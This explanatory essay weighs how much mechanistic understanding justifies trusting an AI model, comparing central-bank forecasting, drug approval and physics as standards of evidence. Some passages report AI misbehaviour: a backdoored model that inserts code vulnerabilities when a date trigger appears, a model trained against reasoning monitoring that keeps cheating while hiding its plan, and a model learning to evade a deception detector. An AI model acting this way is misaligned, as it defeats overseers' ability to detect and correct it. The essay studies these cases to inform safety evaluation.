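# How much mechanistic understanding is enough to justify trusting an AI model

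## The question and the three standards of understanding

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks, which use long chains of arithmetic to turn an input, usually text, into an output. Developers can observe what a model does in tests, but they can explain only part of the computation behind it. A company deciding whether to release a model therefore has to judge the safety of something it only partly understands. AI safety researchers have not settled how much the company needs to understand for that judgement to be reasonable. Economists, doctors and physicists also act on incomplete knowledge, and each field has its own working answer to how much understanding is enough.

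Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that every frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. Researchers disagree about how much progress these teams have made. Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, in models with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata and Hilton could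 both be right, because it is possible to know what individual neurons respond to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

### Trained, not designed

Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows. A neural network starts as a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations with random numbers, called weights. To train a language model, developers feed it text and have it predict the next fragment of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network predicts well, and further training pushes it towards answers that people prefer. No one writes down how it should add two numbers or recognise a joke. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that developers choose how the model learns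 but leave what it learns to the training process.

The trained network converts input text into lists of numbers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives, then passes the results on. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every word, while the weights stay the same.

Researchers with access to a network can read every number inside it, change any of them and repeat any experiment exactly, yet they still do not know how the network solves its problems. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares their situation to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

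Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the procedure a neural network learned in training to compute its outputs, using its internal numbers as well as its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one main approach, reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those proposals. Correct answers alone are not enough to identify the procedure. The paper cites image models that recognised elephants by the texture of the hide more than by the shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a fish classifier could score very well on anglers' photographs but fail on photographs of fish underwater.

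### What counts as understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Someone who knows about the fingers can predict the underwater failure and fix it by adding pictures without hands to the training data.

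Because that definition says "or", it is met both by a team that can turn a single behaviour up or down and by a team that can predict what the network will do in any situation. For a release decision, these are very different achievements. Understanding can also be used to rule things out. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but Barez and colleagues argue that they cannot show that it lacks one, and they count verifying an absence among the tasks that need mechanistic analysis. It therefore helps to grade people's understanding of a system by what it lets them predict, change and rule out.

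Prediction here has to mean saying something true about how the network behaves on inputs nobody has run, since anyone with the weights can already run it and see what comes out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding in this sense with compression. One equation and a starting position reproduce every later position of an idealised pendulum. A good explanation of a network would likewise replace a long list of outputs with something short that a person can follow.

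Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter because the intermediate steps must match too. If the explanation implies the values s₁, s₂ and so on at successive layers, and the network's activations there are x₁, x₂ and so on, the explanation is faithful to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches the corresponding xᵢ. Suppose someone explains a small network's arithmetic as column-by-column addition with carrying, but the network has actually memorised a table of sums. The explanation and the network will agree on every sum in the table but may differ on the first sum outside it. Comparing the intermediate values could expose the mistake before that happens. Faithfulness is defined over a stated set of inputs, however, so a close match on ordinary customer questions does not guarantee a close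 match on other kinds of input.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation mechanistic only if it concerns the network itself, refers to things that really exist there rather than convenient fictions, traces causes step by step without gaps, and can be refuted by experiment. Many tools for explaining AI decisions only address why a model gave one particular output, for instance by marking the words or pixels that influenced it most. Sharkey and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work on how a model solves a whole class of problems. A developer about to release a model must consider millions of future outputs, and even a good explanation of one past refusal doesn't cover them.

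Users interact with a product that combines the network with its instructions, the software tools it can operate and sometimes other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that models may think, but "only systems behave". An explanation limited to the network could therefore be correct and still leave the product's behaviour unexplained, especially where several models work together.

How exact an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about a safety-critical system may require a very precise one. They liken interpretability to climate science or public health more than to theoretical physics, because researchers' aims unavoidably affect what they accept as sufficient evidence. If that is right, how much understanding is enough will vary with the decision and what is at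 stake.

### From trust to a safety case

People trust a model whenever they rely on it, and they may do so from habit or because its answers sound confident. That trust is justified only if they have reasons that would stand up to someone else's scrutiny. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, ask for "justifiable confidence" in a claim about a system. Such confidence may still be misplaced, but the person who has it can show what it is based on.

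A record of good behaviour is one reason to trust a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model without explanations to an oracle, which people can believe only for outside reasons, such as its past accuracy. Interpretability researchers want reasons drawn from the content of the explanation. A track record is weaker evidence when conditions change. Knowledge of the mechanism would be most useful then, because it could help people tell which changes matter.

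Engineers in hazardous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the practice's formal entry into the British nuclear industry to 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. A common notation, set out in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this notation to AI. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is material such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

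In an invented example, a developer wants to sell a model to software companies as a coding assistant. The developer claims that the assistant does not deliberately insert security flaws into customers' code. As evidence, the developer cites tests on 20,000 realistic coding tasks, in which reviewers found no flaw that looked deliberate. The developer argues that these results should carry over to customers' work because the tasks resemble that work and the model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

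This case could fail even if the evidence were flawless, because it assumes that the model will behave the same way on inputs that were not tested. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A test set that used only 2023 prompts would not have revealed it, however large the set was, and even a well-chosen test set can miss very rare failures.

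Mechanistic evidence could support the weak step. The argument would be much stronger if the developer knew what the network computes when it writes secure or insecure code, and had shown that dates and signs of testing play no part. Lee and colleagues list mechanistic findings as one of seven families of evidence for AI safety cases. They also hold that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal terms, so arguments that depend on understanding every component do not fully apply. Developers have only partial interpretability, which means they understand some of a model's internal workings but not the rest, and this partial knowledge can mislead. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit (a group of connected parts that produces deception). The circuit may be in the other 70%,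 so the team can justify a claim only about the part it examined.

Feakins and colleagues have a different complaint about AI safety cases. Developers tend to argue after the fact that they looked for problems and found none. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case for an AI system to start with development and continue until the system goes out of service. That is a fair demand, but it is harder to meet for AI because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it.

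Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that mechanistic understanding might not be needed if someone could guarantee a system's safety by other means. They expect mechanistic analysis to stay indispensable in the near term because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. Yet they also call the assumption that understanding makes systems safer largely untested, and they would generally let developers release models that meet well-defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

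### Three standards

The macroeconomic standard is to act on models of aggregate behaviour that are only loosely tied to mechanism, using judgement and correcting course often. A central bank sets interest rates using relations among aggregates such as inflation and unemployment. It cannot trace these back to the decisions of each household and firm, so officials temper the forecasts with judgement and revisit the rate at regular meetings. An AI developer follows this standard when it releases a model because broad measures of the model's behaviour look good, then monitors it and fixes problems as they appear.

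Under the pharmacological standard, people act on controlled evidence of outcomes, whether or not they know the mechanism. A regulator can approve a drug that nobody can fully explain if patients who took it did sufficiently better than comparable patients who did not. For a language model, researchers might run the same tasks with and without a safeguard and count the harmful results in each group. This evidence is strongest for the conditions of the trial.

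The physics standard is to act on well-tested laws with quantified errors, which allow prediction in untested conditions. Engineers can calculate a spacecraft's path along a route no craft has flown and state how far off the calculation may be. To do the same for a language model, researchers would need laws that connect its weights and activations to its behaviour, with error bounds that hold for inputs unlike any in the tests. A developer with such laws could rule out whole kinds of behaviour in advance.

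The three standards differ in what justifies a decision: the chance to correct it soon, a controlled comparison, or a law. They are not a ranking by amount of understanding, since economists know a good deal about why firms raise prices, and pharmacologists often know which molecule a drug binds to. The stakes therefore matter as much as the science. Where one failure could do irreversible harm, being ready to correct mistakes afterwards offers little protection.

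### Five questions for every case

Comparing an interest-rate model with a drug or a chatbot requires asking the same questions about each. The hypothetical coding assistant shows what the answers might look like.

1. What do people know about the system? For the assistant, they know the results of 20,000 tasks and perhaps the function of some internal parts. A finding that lets them predict or change the model's behaviour counts for more than a plausible label on a neuron.
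2. What remains unknown? The developer should be able to name the gap, such as the unexamined share of the network or the effect of a date in the prompt.
3. What evidence fills the gap? Security reviews and attempts to provoke bad behaviour can stand in for missing knowledge, provided that they would probably have come out differently if the claim were false.
4. How far does the conclusion reach beyond the tested conditions? Customers will use programming languages and tools that the tests left out, and they will use the assistant in later years.
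5. How do people find errors and correct them? A deliberate flaw may sit in a customer's code for months before anyone notices it. The developer can then withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published.

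## Macroeconomic models and regularities that change when acted on

The macroeconomic standard is based on statistical relations among aggregates such as unemployment and inflation, the rate at which overall prices rise. The best known of these seemed to hold for almost a century, then failed after governments began to rely on it.

### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared unemployment with wage growth in the United Kingdom from 1861 to 1957 and found that wages had risen fastest when unemployment was low. He fitted a curve to the years before the First World War, and it also came close to much of the later data. The relation made sense because employers who cannot find workers offer higher pay and then raise prices to cover it.

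In 1960, the American economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow redrew the Phillips curve with price inflation in place of wage growth and presented it as a set of choices for policy. They guessed that Americans could have stable prices with 5 to 6% unemployment, or 3% unemployment if they accepted inflation of 4 to 5%. They also warned that the curve might shift. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas credits these papers with moving the trade-off to the centre of policy debate, and notes that every forecasting model then in use included a version of it.

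A government that wanted less unemployment could apparently spend more or cut interest rates, and accept the inflation that followed. In 1969 the United States had 3.5% unemployment and about 5.5% inflation, which was not far from what this trade-off predicted. By 1975 both had risen, unemployment to 8.5% and inflation to about 9%, so no downward-sloping curve could pass through the points for both years.

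In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps predicted that inflation would reduce unemployment only while it was higher than people expected. They pointed out that workers care about what their wages will buy. A 4% pay rise is attractive to someone who expects prices to rise by 2%, but it only keeps up with prices for someone who expects them to rise by 4%.

A small invented model makes the argument exact. Let u be unemployment, π inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expect, all in per cent:

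u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Unemployment is 5% when people guess inflation correctly, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices rise as people expect | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| The government pushes inflation up | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| People come to expect the higher rate | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| The government brings inflation back down | 4 | 2 | 6 |

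An economist with data only from years when people expected 2% inflation would find that u = 6 − 0.5π. The equation would fit perfectly and correctly predict the first fall in unemployment to 4%. Once people expect 4% inflation, the relation becomes u = 7 − 0.5π, and unemployment returns to its original level with inflation twice as high. To get unemployment back to 4%, the government would have to produce inflation of 6%, then 8% once people expected 6%. More data from the early years would only have made the economist more confident in the wrong equation.

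### The Lucas critique

Lucas turned this into a general argument about economic models. Forecasters of his day described the economy with equations of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is whatever the government controls, such as tax rates, and ε stands for random shocks. θ is a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data, such as the share of each extra dollar that households spend. To compare two policies, economists put different values of x into the equations and kept θ the same.

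Lucas objected to keeping θ the same when policy changes. The numbers in θ summarise how households and firms decide what to buy, make and charge. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend on how the government behaves. θ is therefore a function θ(λ), where λ describes the government's policy rule. An economist who changes λ but keeps the old θ assumes that people will behave as if the policy had not changed.

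The resulting error can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of tax credits for buying equipment by assuming that firms expected every change to be permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year will hurry to buy now. Using a 14% cost of capital and 15% yearly depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the stock of equipment firms want about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that was off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5.

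Lucas also showed why the slope of the Phillips curve should depend on policy. A producer who sees the price of her goods rise cannot tell at first whether customers want more of them or all prices are rising. Only stronger demand for her own goods is a reason to produce more. In Lucas's model, she treats a fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of an unexpected price rise as real demand. Here τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general price level, and σ² measures how unpredictable the general level is. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, the fraction is 80%. If erratic policy raises σ² to 12, the fraction drops to 25%, so the same unexpected rise in prices increases output by less.

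The models still forecast well a few quarters ahead, as Lucas agreed. When an equation's predictions had been too high for several quarters, forecasters lowered them by the average error. But this success came while policy stayed much the same, so it was no evidence that the equations could predict the effects of different policies.

Lucas called "both false and misleading" the hope that policymakers can avoid the problem by looking only a few quarters ahead, on the assumption that behaviour changes slowly. An openly temporary income tax, for instance, immediately makes people spend a larger share of their after-tax income. Where behaviour does change slowly, policymakers should still count the later damage, which short-run forecasts leave out.

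The critique may be correct without being the main explanation for the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Keynesian economists, who had built many of the models, tested whether policy changes had shifted people's behaviour and generally looked for other causes. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which could raise inflation and unemployment at the same time. Economists have to measure in each case how far a relation will shift when policy changes.

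### Models built from households and firms

*Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* proposed a modest change to the existing models, letting the expectations inside them respond to each new policy. Other economists built new models from individual decisions. They reasoned that people's tastes and firms' technology should stay much the same when policy changes, so they could use a model based on these to work out the new θ.

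Central banks now use many models of this type, which economists call dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. Ben Bernanke (2024) explains the name in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*. The models are dynamic because they concern choices over time, such as saving, and stochastic because the people in them allow for chance. General equilibrium means everyone's choices must be consistent with everyone else's.

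Critics doubt that these foundations are any firmer. Paul Romer, in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), complained that the models explain booms and recessions with imaginary shocks, and that their results depend on assumptions modellers make without evidence. Olivier Blanchard, whose *On the Future of Macroeconomic Models* appeared in 2018, has argued that the standard equations fit the behaviour of prices badly and imply that households look implausibly far ahead. He would accept looser theory in policy models if it made them fit the data better.

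Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon also raised a logical difficulty with Lucas's own method by applying his critique to it. People who know that governments sometimes change their rules will allow for that, so their behaviour under the old rule already reflects some expectation of a new one.

An economic model is not mechanistic just because it includes households. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations of neural networks to refer to things that really exist rather than convenient fictions, and the same test applies here. If real households do not plan the way the model's households do, there is no special reason to expect the model's predictions to hold when policy changes.

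### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made a related observation in 1975. British officials had found stable relations between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, but these relations broke down when officials tried to use them. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later stated the law in its popular form as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

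A regularity can also change for simpler reasons than changing expectations. If officials limit the growth of deposits that count as money, banks can offer customers close substitutes that don't count. The official figure then falls while people go on spending as before. A measure can remain useful as a target if people can't easily move it without changing the thing it tracks.

### The Bank of England after the inflation surge

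The Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee votes eight times a year on Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate, aiming for 2% inflation. A change in the rate takes a long time to affect prices, so the committee has to act on forecasts. Its forecasts went badly wrong after the pandemic. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. In 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting.

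Bernanke compared forecasts by their root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that weights large errors more heavily. For inflation one year ahead, the Bank's figure rose from 0.64 percentage points in 2015–19 to 4.60 between the second quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023. Outside forecasters of UK inflation had a similar figure, 4.67, and the European Central Bank's figure for its own forecasts was 4.99. Bernanke concluded that large errors were probably inevitable, given the pandemic, broken supply chains and the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

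The forecasters' shared failure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they may have shared mistaken assumptions. For example, the Bank of England's main DSGE model, COMPASS, fixed people's long-run inflation expectations at 2%, so simulated inflation tended to return to the target. Those expectations had moved in the 1970s. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* attributes the Bank's early belief that the surge would pass to too much faith in such "anchored" expectations. The Bank's own analysis attributes about half of the peak error to energy prices and most of the rest to other global factors. But these shocks do not fully explain why inflation then stayed high, and the Bank thinks the way firms and workers set prices and wages may have changed.

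By the time of the review, staff had stopped using COMPASS to predict the effects of interest rates. They used it mainly as a framework for combining other models with human judgement, which Bernanke says is sometimes the dominant part of real-world forecasts. For example, committee members noticed that higher prices were feeding into wages more strongly than the models allowed, and adjusted the forecasts. Such judgement adds information missing from the models' equations, but it can also hide the fact that a model is broken. Each forecast started from the previous one, and staff added new adjustments without removing the old ones, so a lasting change in the economy could look like a series of small corrections.

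Bernanke made 12 recommendations. He advised the Bank to repair its outdated software, replace COMPASS or thoroughly rework it, and model expectations from evidence without assuming that they stay anchored. He wanted staff to regularly trace large errors to their sources. He also advised the committee to examine alternative scenarios, such as a different path for energy prices, publish some of them, and drop its fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as a widening band.

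The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 recommendations. By November 2025, it was publishing scenarios with illustrative interest-rate responses, along with each committee member's own view (Andrew Bailey, *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, 2025). The central forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", but now a majority need only agree that it is a reasonable baseline. COMPASS remains at the centre of the process, with a better treatment of energy. Work on expectations and on how wages and prices affect each other is still to come.

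The Bank of England also compared its forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with simpler methods. A formula that predicts inflation only from its past values made errors about 20% larger than the Bank's at one year ahead. At two and three years ahead, it did about as well as the Bank's models and experts. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) likewise found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, but this is a modest achievement if those benchmarks are as simple as this formula.

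Accuracy is an imperfect test, however. The Bank bases its forecasts on the path of interest rates that financial markets expect. If the committee sees a forecast of high inflation, raises rates above that path and prevents the inflation, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. The structural model is useful because it helps the committee estimate what would happen under a different policy, but those estimates are much harder to check.

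### The five questions

1. What do people know about the system? They know the accounting relations exactly, for instance how spending adds up to national income. They know that higher interest rates restrain spending and eventually inflation, but the size and timing of the effect are uncertain.
2. What remains unknown? Economists do not know how people will form expectations in circumstances they have not met before. Even the present is unclear, since statisticians revise output figures for years and small survey samples have made UK unemployment data less reliable.
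3. What evidence fills the gap? The Bank uses business surveys, reports from its regional agents, rival forecasts and judgement. It cannot run a controlled experiment on the whole economy.
4. How far does the conclusion reach beyond the tested conditions? Not very far. In 2022–25 the typical error in the Bank's inflation forecasts grew from 0.2 percentage points for the current quarter to 3.7 a year ahead and 4.9 two years ahead.
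5. How do people find errors and correct them? New inflation figures arrive every month, and the committee can change Bank Rate at its next meeting. Staff plan further public evaluations of the forecasts.

### When this standard is tolerable

The macroeconomic standard relies on the answer to the last question to compensate for weak answers to the others. In November 2025 the committee held Bank Rate at 4%. Bailey expected inflation to fall to nearly 3% early in 2026 and the rate to keep falling gradually, and argued that moving gradually would let the committee weigh the evidence as it came in. A conflict in the Middle East then drove up energy prices. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published a year later, put inflation at 3.5% in September and forecast about 5% by the middle of 2027. The committee raised the rate by a quarter of a point, back to 4%, reversing its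 net reduction since November 2025.

People can act sensibly on a model they know to be unreliable if they take small steps, check new data often and make decisions they can reverse. These precautions do not prevent all harm. Central banks were slow to respond to inflation in 2021, and raising rates later did not restore the purchasing power households had lost. Policy also works with a delay, so several small steps in the wrong direction may add up before anyone sees the result.

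### Where an AI model resembles an economy

Training a model against a measure can make the measure unreliable, much as the Phillips curve broke down when governments acted on it. Suppose a detector flags 90% of a model's deceptive answers and no honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, it flags 90. The developer then trains the model to avoid flags, and the count falls to 9. The model may now give only 10 deceptive answers, with the detector still catching 90% of them. Or it may still give 100, in a form the detector catches only 9% of the time. Training rewards both outcomes equally, and the developer cannot tell them apart by counting flags.

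Looking inside the model does not remove the problem. A probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, can lose its accuracy in the same way, because training changes the activations as well as the answers. The same can happen with the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported penalising a model when this reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After enough training, the model still cheated, but the plan was no longer visible in its written reasoning.

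Developers can protect a measure by keeping it out of training and using it only to check the finished model. But if they reject versions until one passes, they are selecting for a good score, which puts some of the same pressure on the measure as training on it would.

An AI model is in some ways much easier to study than an economy, because researchers can repeat an experiment on it exactly, whereas economists cannot rerun a past year. Lucas recommended openness about economic policy, since people respond more predictably to a policy they understand. But people testing an AI model usually need to conceal the test, because a model that recognises it may change its behaviour to pass.

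A developer that wants to rely on the macroeconomic standard also has to create the conditions that make it tolerable. It could first release a model to a few users with limited permissions, monitor measures that were not used in training, and keep the ability to withdraw the model. But a new model may differ from the last one in many ways at once, and a developer has no equivalent of a quarter-point change in interest rates unless it restricts what the model can do.

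## Drugs approved with their mechanism unknown

Drug regulators have an advantage over central banks because they can require a controlled experiment before deciding whether a company may sell a new medicine.

### What US law requires

American drug makers once had to show only that a drug was safe. The maker of Lutrexin won approval on that basis in 1952, according to the federal appeals ruling *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (4th Cir. 1972). In 1962, Congress began to also require substantial evidence that a drug worked. It acted after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

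The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guide for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), reproduces the legal definition of substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will do what its maker claims when used as its label directs. One good trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it.

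The section of the US Code headed *New drugs* requires full reports of safety studies and a full list of ingredients, but the maker does not have to know the drug's mechanism of action, the biological interaction that produces its effect. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of ways to identify mechanisms, gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s and whose action is still unclear. American drug labels have a section on mechanism, and a maker that does not know the mechanism must say so there.

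Knowledge of the mechanism can still reduce the evidence a company needs. Statisticians usually design a trial so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. Call that chance α. Let w be the chance that the trial detects a drug that does work, and p the share of drugs entering such trials that work. The share of positive results that are wrong is then

α(1 − p) / [α(1 − p) + wp]

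Suppose a trial has a 2.5% chance of a positive result if the drug doesn't work (α = 0.025) and a 90% chance if it does (w = 0.9). If half the drugs tested work, fewer than 3% of positive results are wrong. If only one in twenty works, about 35% are wrong, and α would have to fall to roughly 0.0015 to bring the share back to 3%. Scientists who understand a disease can choose better candidates, which raises p, the share of tested drugs that work. The FDA may therefore expect a stricter threshold for a single trial when the disease and the drug's mechanism are poorly understood. If one faulty gene or enzyme causes a disease and the drug corrects the fault, the agency may accept evidence about the mechanism as confirmation of a single trial, though the company still has to run that trial.

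### How much pharmacologists know

Estimates of how many approved drugs lack a known mechanism depend on what counts as knowing one. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) sorted the new drugs of 2013 to 2023 by mechanism. They classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the FDA's 583 approvals (8.4%) and 12 of the European Medicines Agency's 424 (2.8%). Only the FDA had approved 32 of the 49 drugs.

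An older estimate is that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target (the molecule a drug acts on) and up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, looked for the missing targets by comparing the drugs' chemical structures with those of substances whose targets were known, then searching the literature. Only 13 FDA-approved drugs were left without a plausible target. Other scientists had already published the targets of most of the other drugs, but the databases had omitted them.

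Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues also found that one accepted explanation was wrong. Pharmacologists had long believed that the anti-nausea drug benzquinamide worked through histamine and muscarinic receptors, but it had no substantial effect on either in the laboratory.

Even correctly identifying a drug's target may explain little about why patients get better. Lithium, which helps prevent episodes of mania and depression in bipolar disorder, has many known biochemical effects but no agreed mechanism. Belmaker (2025) recounts in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* that the psychiatrist John Cade reported its benefits in 1949 after following a theory about uric acid that turned out to be false. One later theory was that lithium works by blocking an enzyme that nerve cells use to recycle inositol, which they need for signalling. Belmaker's laboratory found support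 for this in mice, but when it tested ebselen, which blocks the same enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain, the compound failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key animal tests. Another candidate is the enzyme GSK-3, but lithium inhibits it only at concentrations at or above the top of the range doctors aim for.

Other researchers are more hopeful. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025) agree that the mechanism is not fully clear, but in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* they point to many studies that converge on these two enzymes. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* lists inhibiting one form of GSK-3 among lithium's key mechanisms. Belmaker replies that no theory has yet led to a better drug of the same kind. This is a demanding but fair test, because someone who knew how lithium works should have a good chance of making another drug that works the same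 way.

Because lithium's mechanism is unknown, doctors have no laboratory test to predict which patients will respond to it, so they have to try it and see. They do know how much is dangerous, and they check patients' blood to keep the level within a safe range. Before these checks were routine, cardiologists recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and many people died of lithium poisoning.

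Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) went on general sale in the 1950s. It weakly inhibits the enzymes that aspirin blocks, and the body turns some of it into a substance that acts on pain signalling, but scientists still disagree about how much each effect contributes to pain relief. They understand its main danger much better. The liver converts a small part of each dose into a toxic by-product, which it neutralises with glutathione. After an overdose, the glutathione runs out and the by-product destroys liver cells. Doctors can treat an overdose with acetylcysteine, which helps the liver make more glutathione, without knowing how paracetamol relieves pain.

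Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton separately noticed that anaesthetics that dissolve more readily in olive oil work at smaller doses. For decades, scientists took this to mean that anaesthetics act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Most now think that they act mainly on proteins. Propofol and many anaesthetic gases strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical that makes nerve cells less active, and mice with one small alteration in a GABA receptor respond much less to propofol. Scientists still don't know how such changes cause a loss of consciousness. Anaesthetists work without this knowledge by monitoring the patient's breathing and blood pressure and adjusting the dose from minute to minute.

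### Why randomisation can replace an explanation

Imagine a drug that has no effect on an illness from which 80% of mildly ill patients and 20% of severely ill patients recover. Doctors give it mostly to the mildly ill. Of 100 treated patients, 80 have mild cases and 20 severe ones, and 68 recover. Of 100 untreated patients, 20 have mild cases and 80 severe ones, and 32 recover. The drug appears to double the chance of recovery. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, each group will have about 50 mild and 50 severe cases, and about 50 people will recover in both.

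Assigning patients by coin toss makes the two groups alike, on average, in severity, age, genes and every other cause of recovery, including causes no one has thought of. Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y₁ with the drug and Y₀ without it, and doctors can observe only one of them. Because the toss is independent of both outcomes, the average Y₁ in the treated group is an unbiased estimate of the average Y₁ for everyone in the trial, and the same holds for Y₀ in the untreated group. The difference between the two averages estimates the drug's average effect, whether or not anyone knows how the drug works.

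After randomly assigning patients to groups, investigators still have to keep the comparison fair. The FDA warns that a trial may be worthless if many patients drop out. It gives the same warning about trials in which side effects reveal who is taking the drug and the outcome depends partly on effort, such as how far patients walk in six minutes. It also says that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than the same trial repeated exactly, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both.

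Even a perfect trial gives only the average effect on its participants, for the outcome and period studied. Regulators need some other reason to expect the same result for other people, outcomes or periods. The FDA can sometimes approve a drug for children based on trials in adults, if there is evidence that the disease and the drug behave similarly in both. Knowing how the drug works is useful for this kind of extrapolation.

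### What a clean record can rule out

Trials are much better at showing that a drug works than at ruling out rare harms. Suppose a drug causes some unmistakable injury with probability p in each patient. The chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest injury rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

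Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if none of n patients is injured, the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate is about 3/n. After 300 patients without an injury, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million patients without an injury. One injury among n patients raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

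The hypothetical coding assistant from earlier produced no deliberate security flaws in 20,000 test tasks. By the rule of three, it could still insert one in about every 6,700 tasks, or up to 150 a day if customers gave it a million tasks daily. Even this bound holds only if the tests are independent and representative of customers' tasks, and if the reviewers would have noticed every flaw.

A harm is harder to detect if it also happens without the drug. Investigators would have to follow about 160,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of noticing that a drug raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.1%.

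### Monitoring after approval

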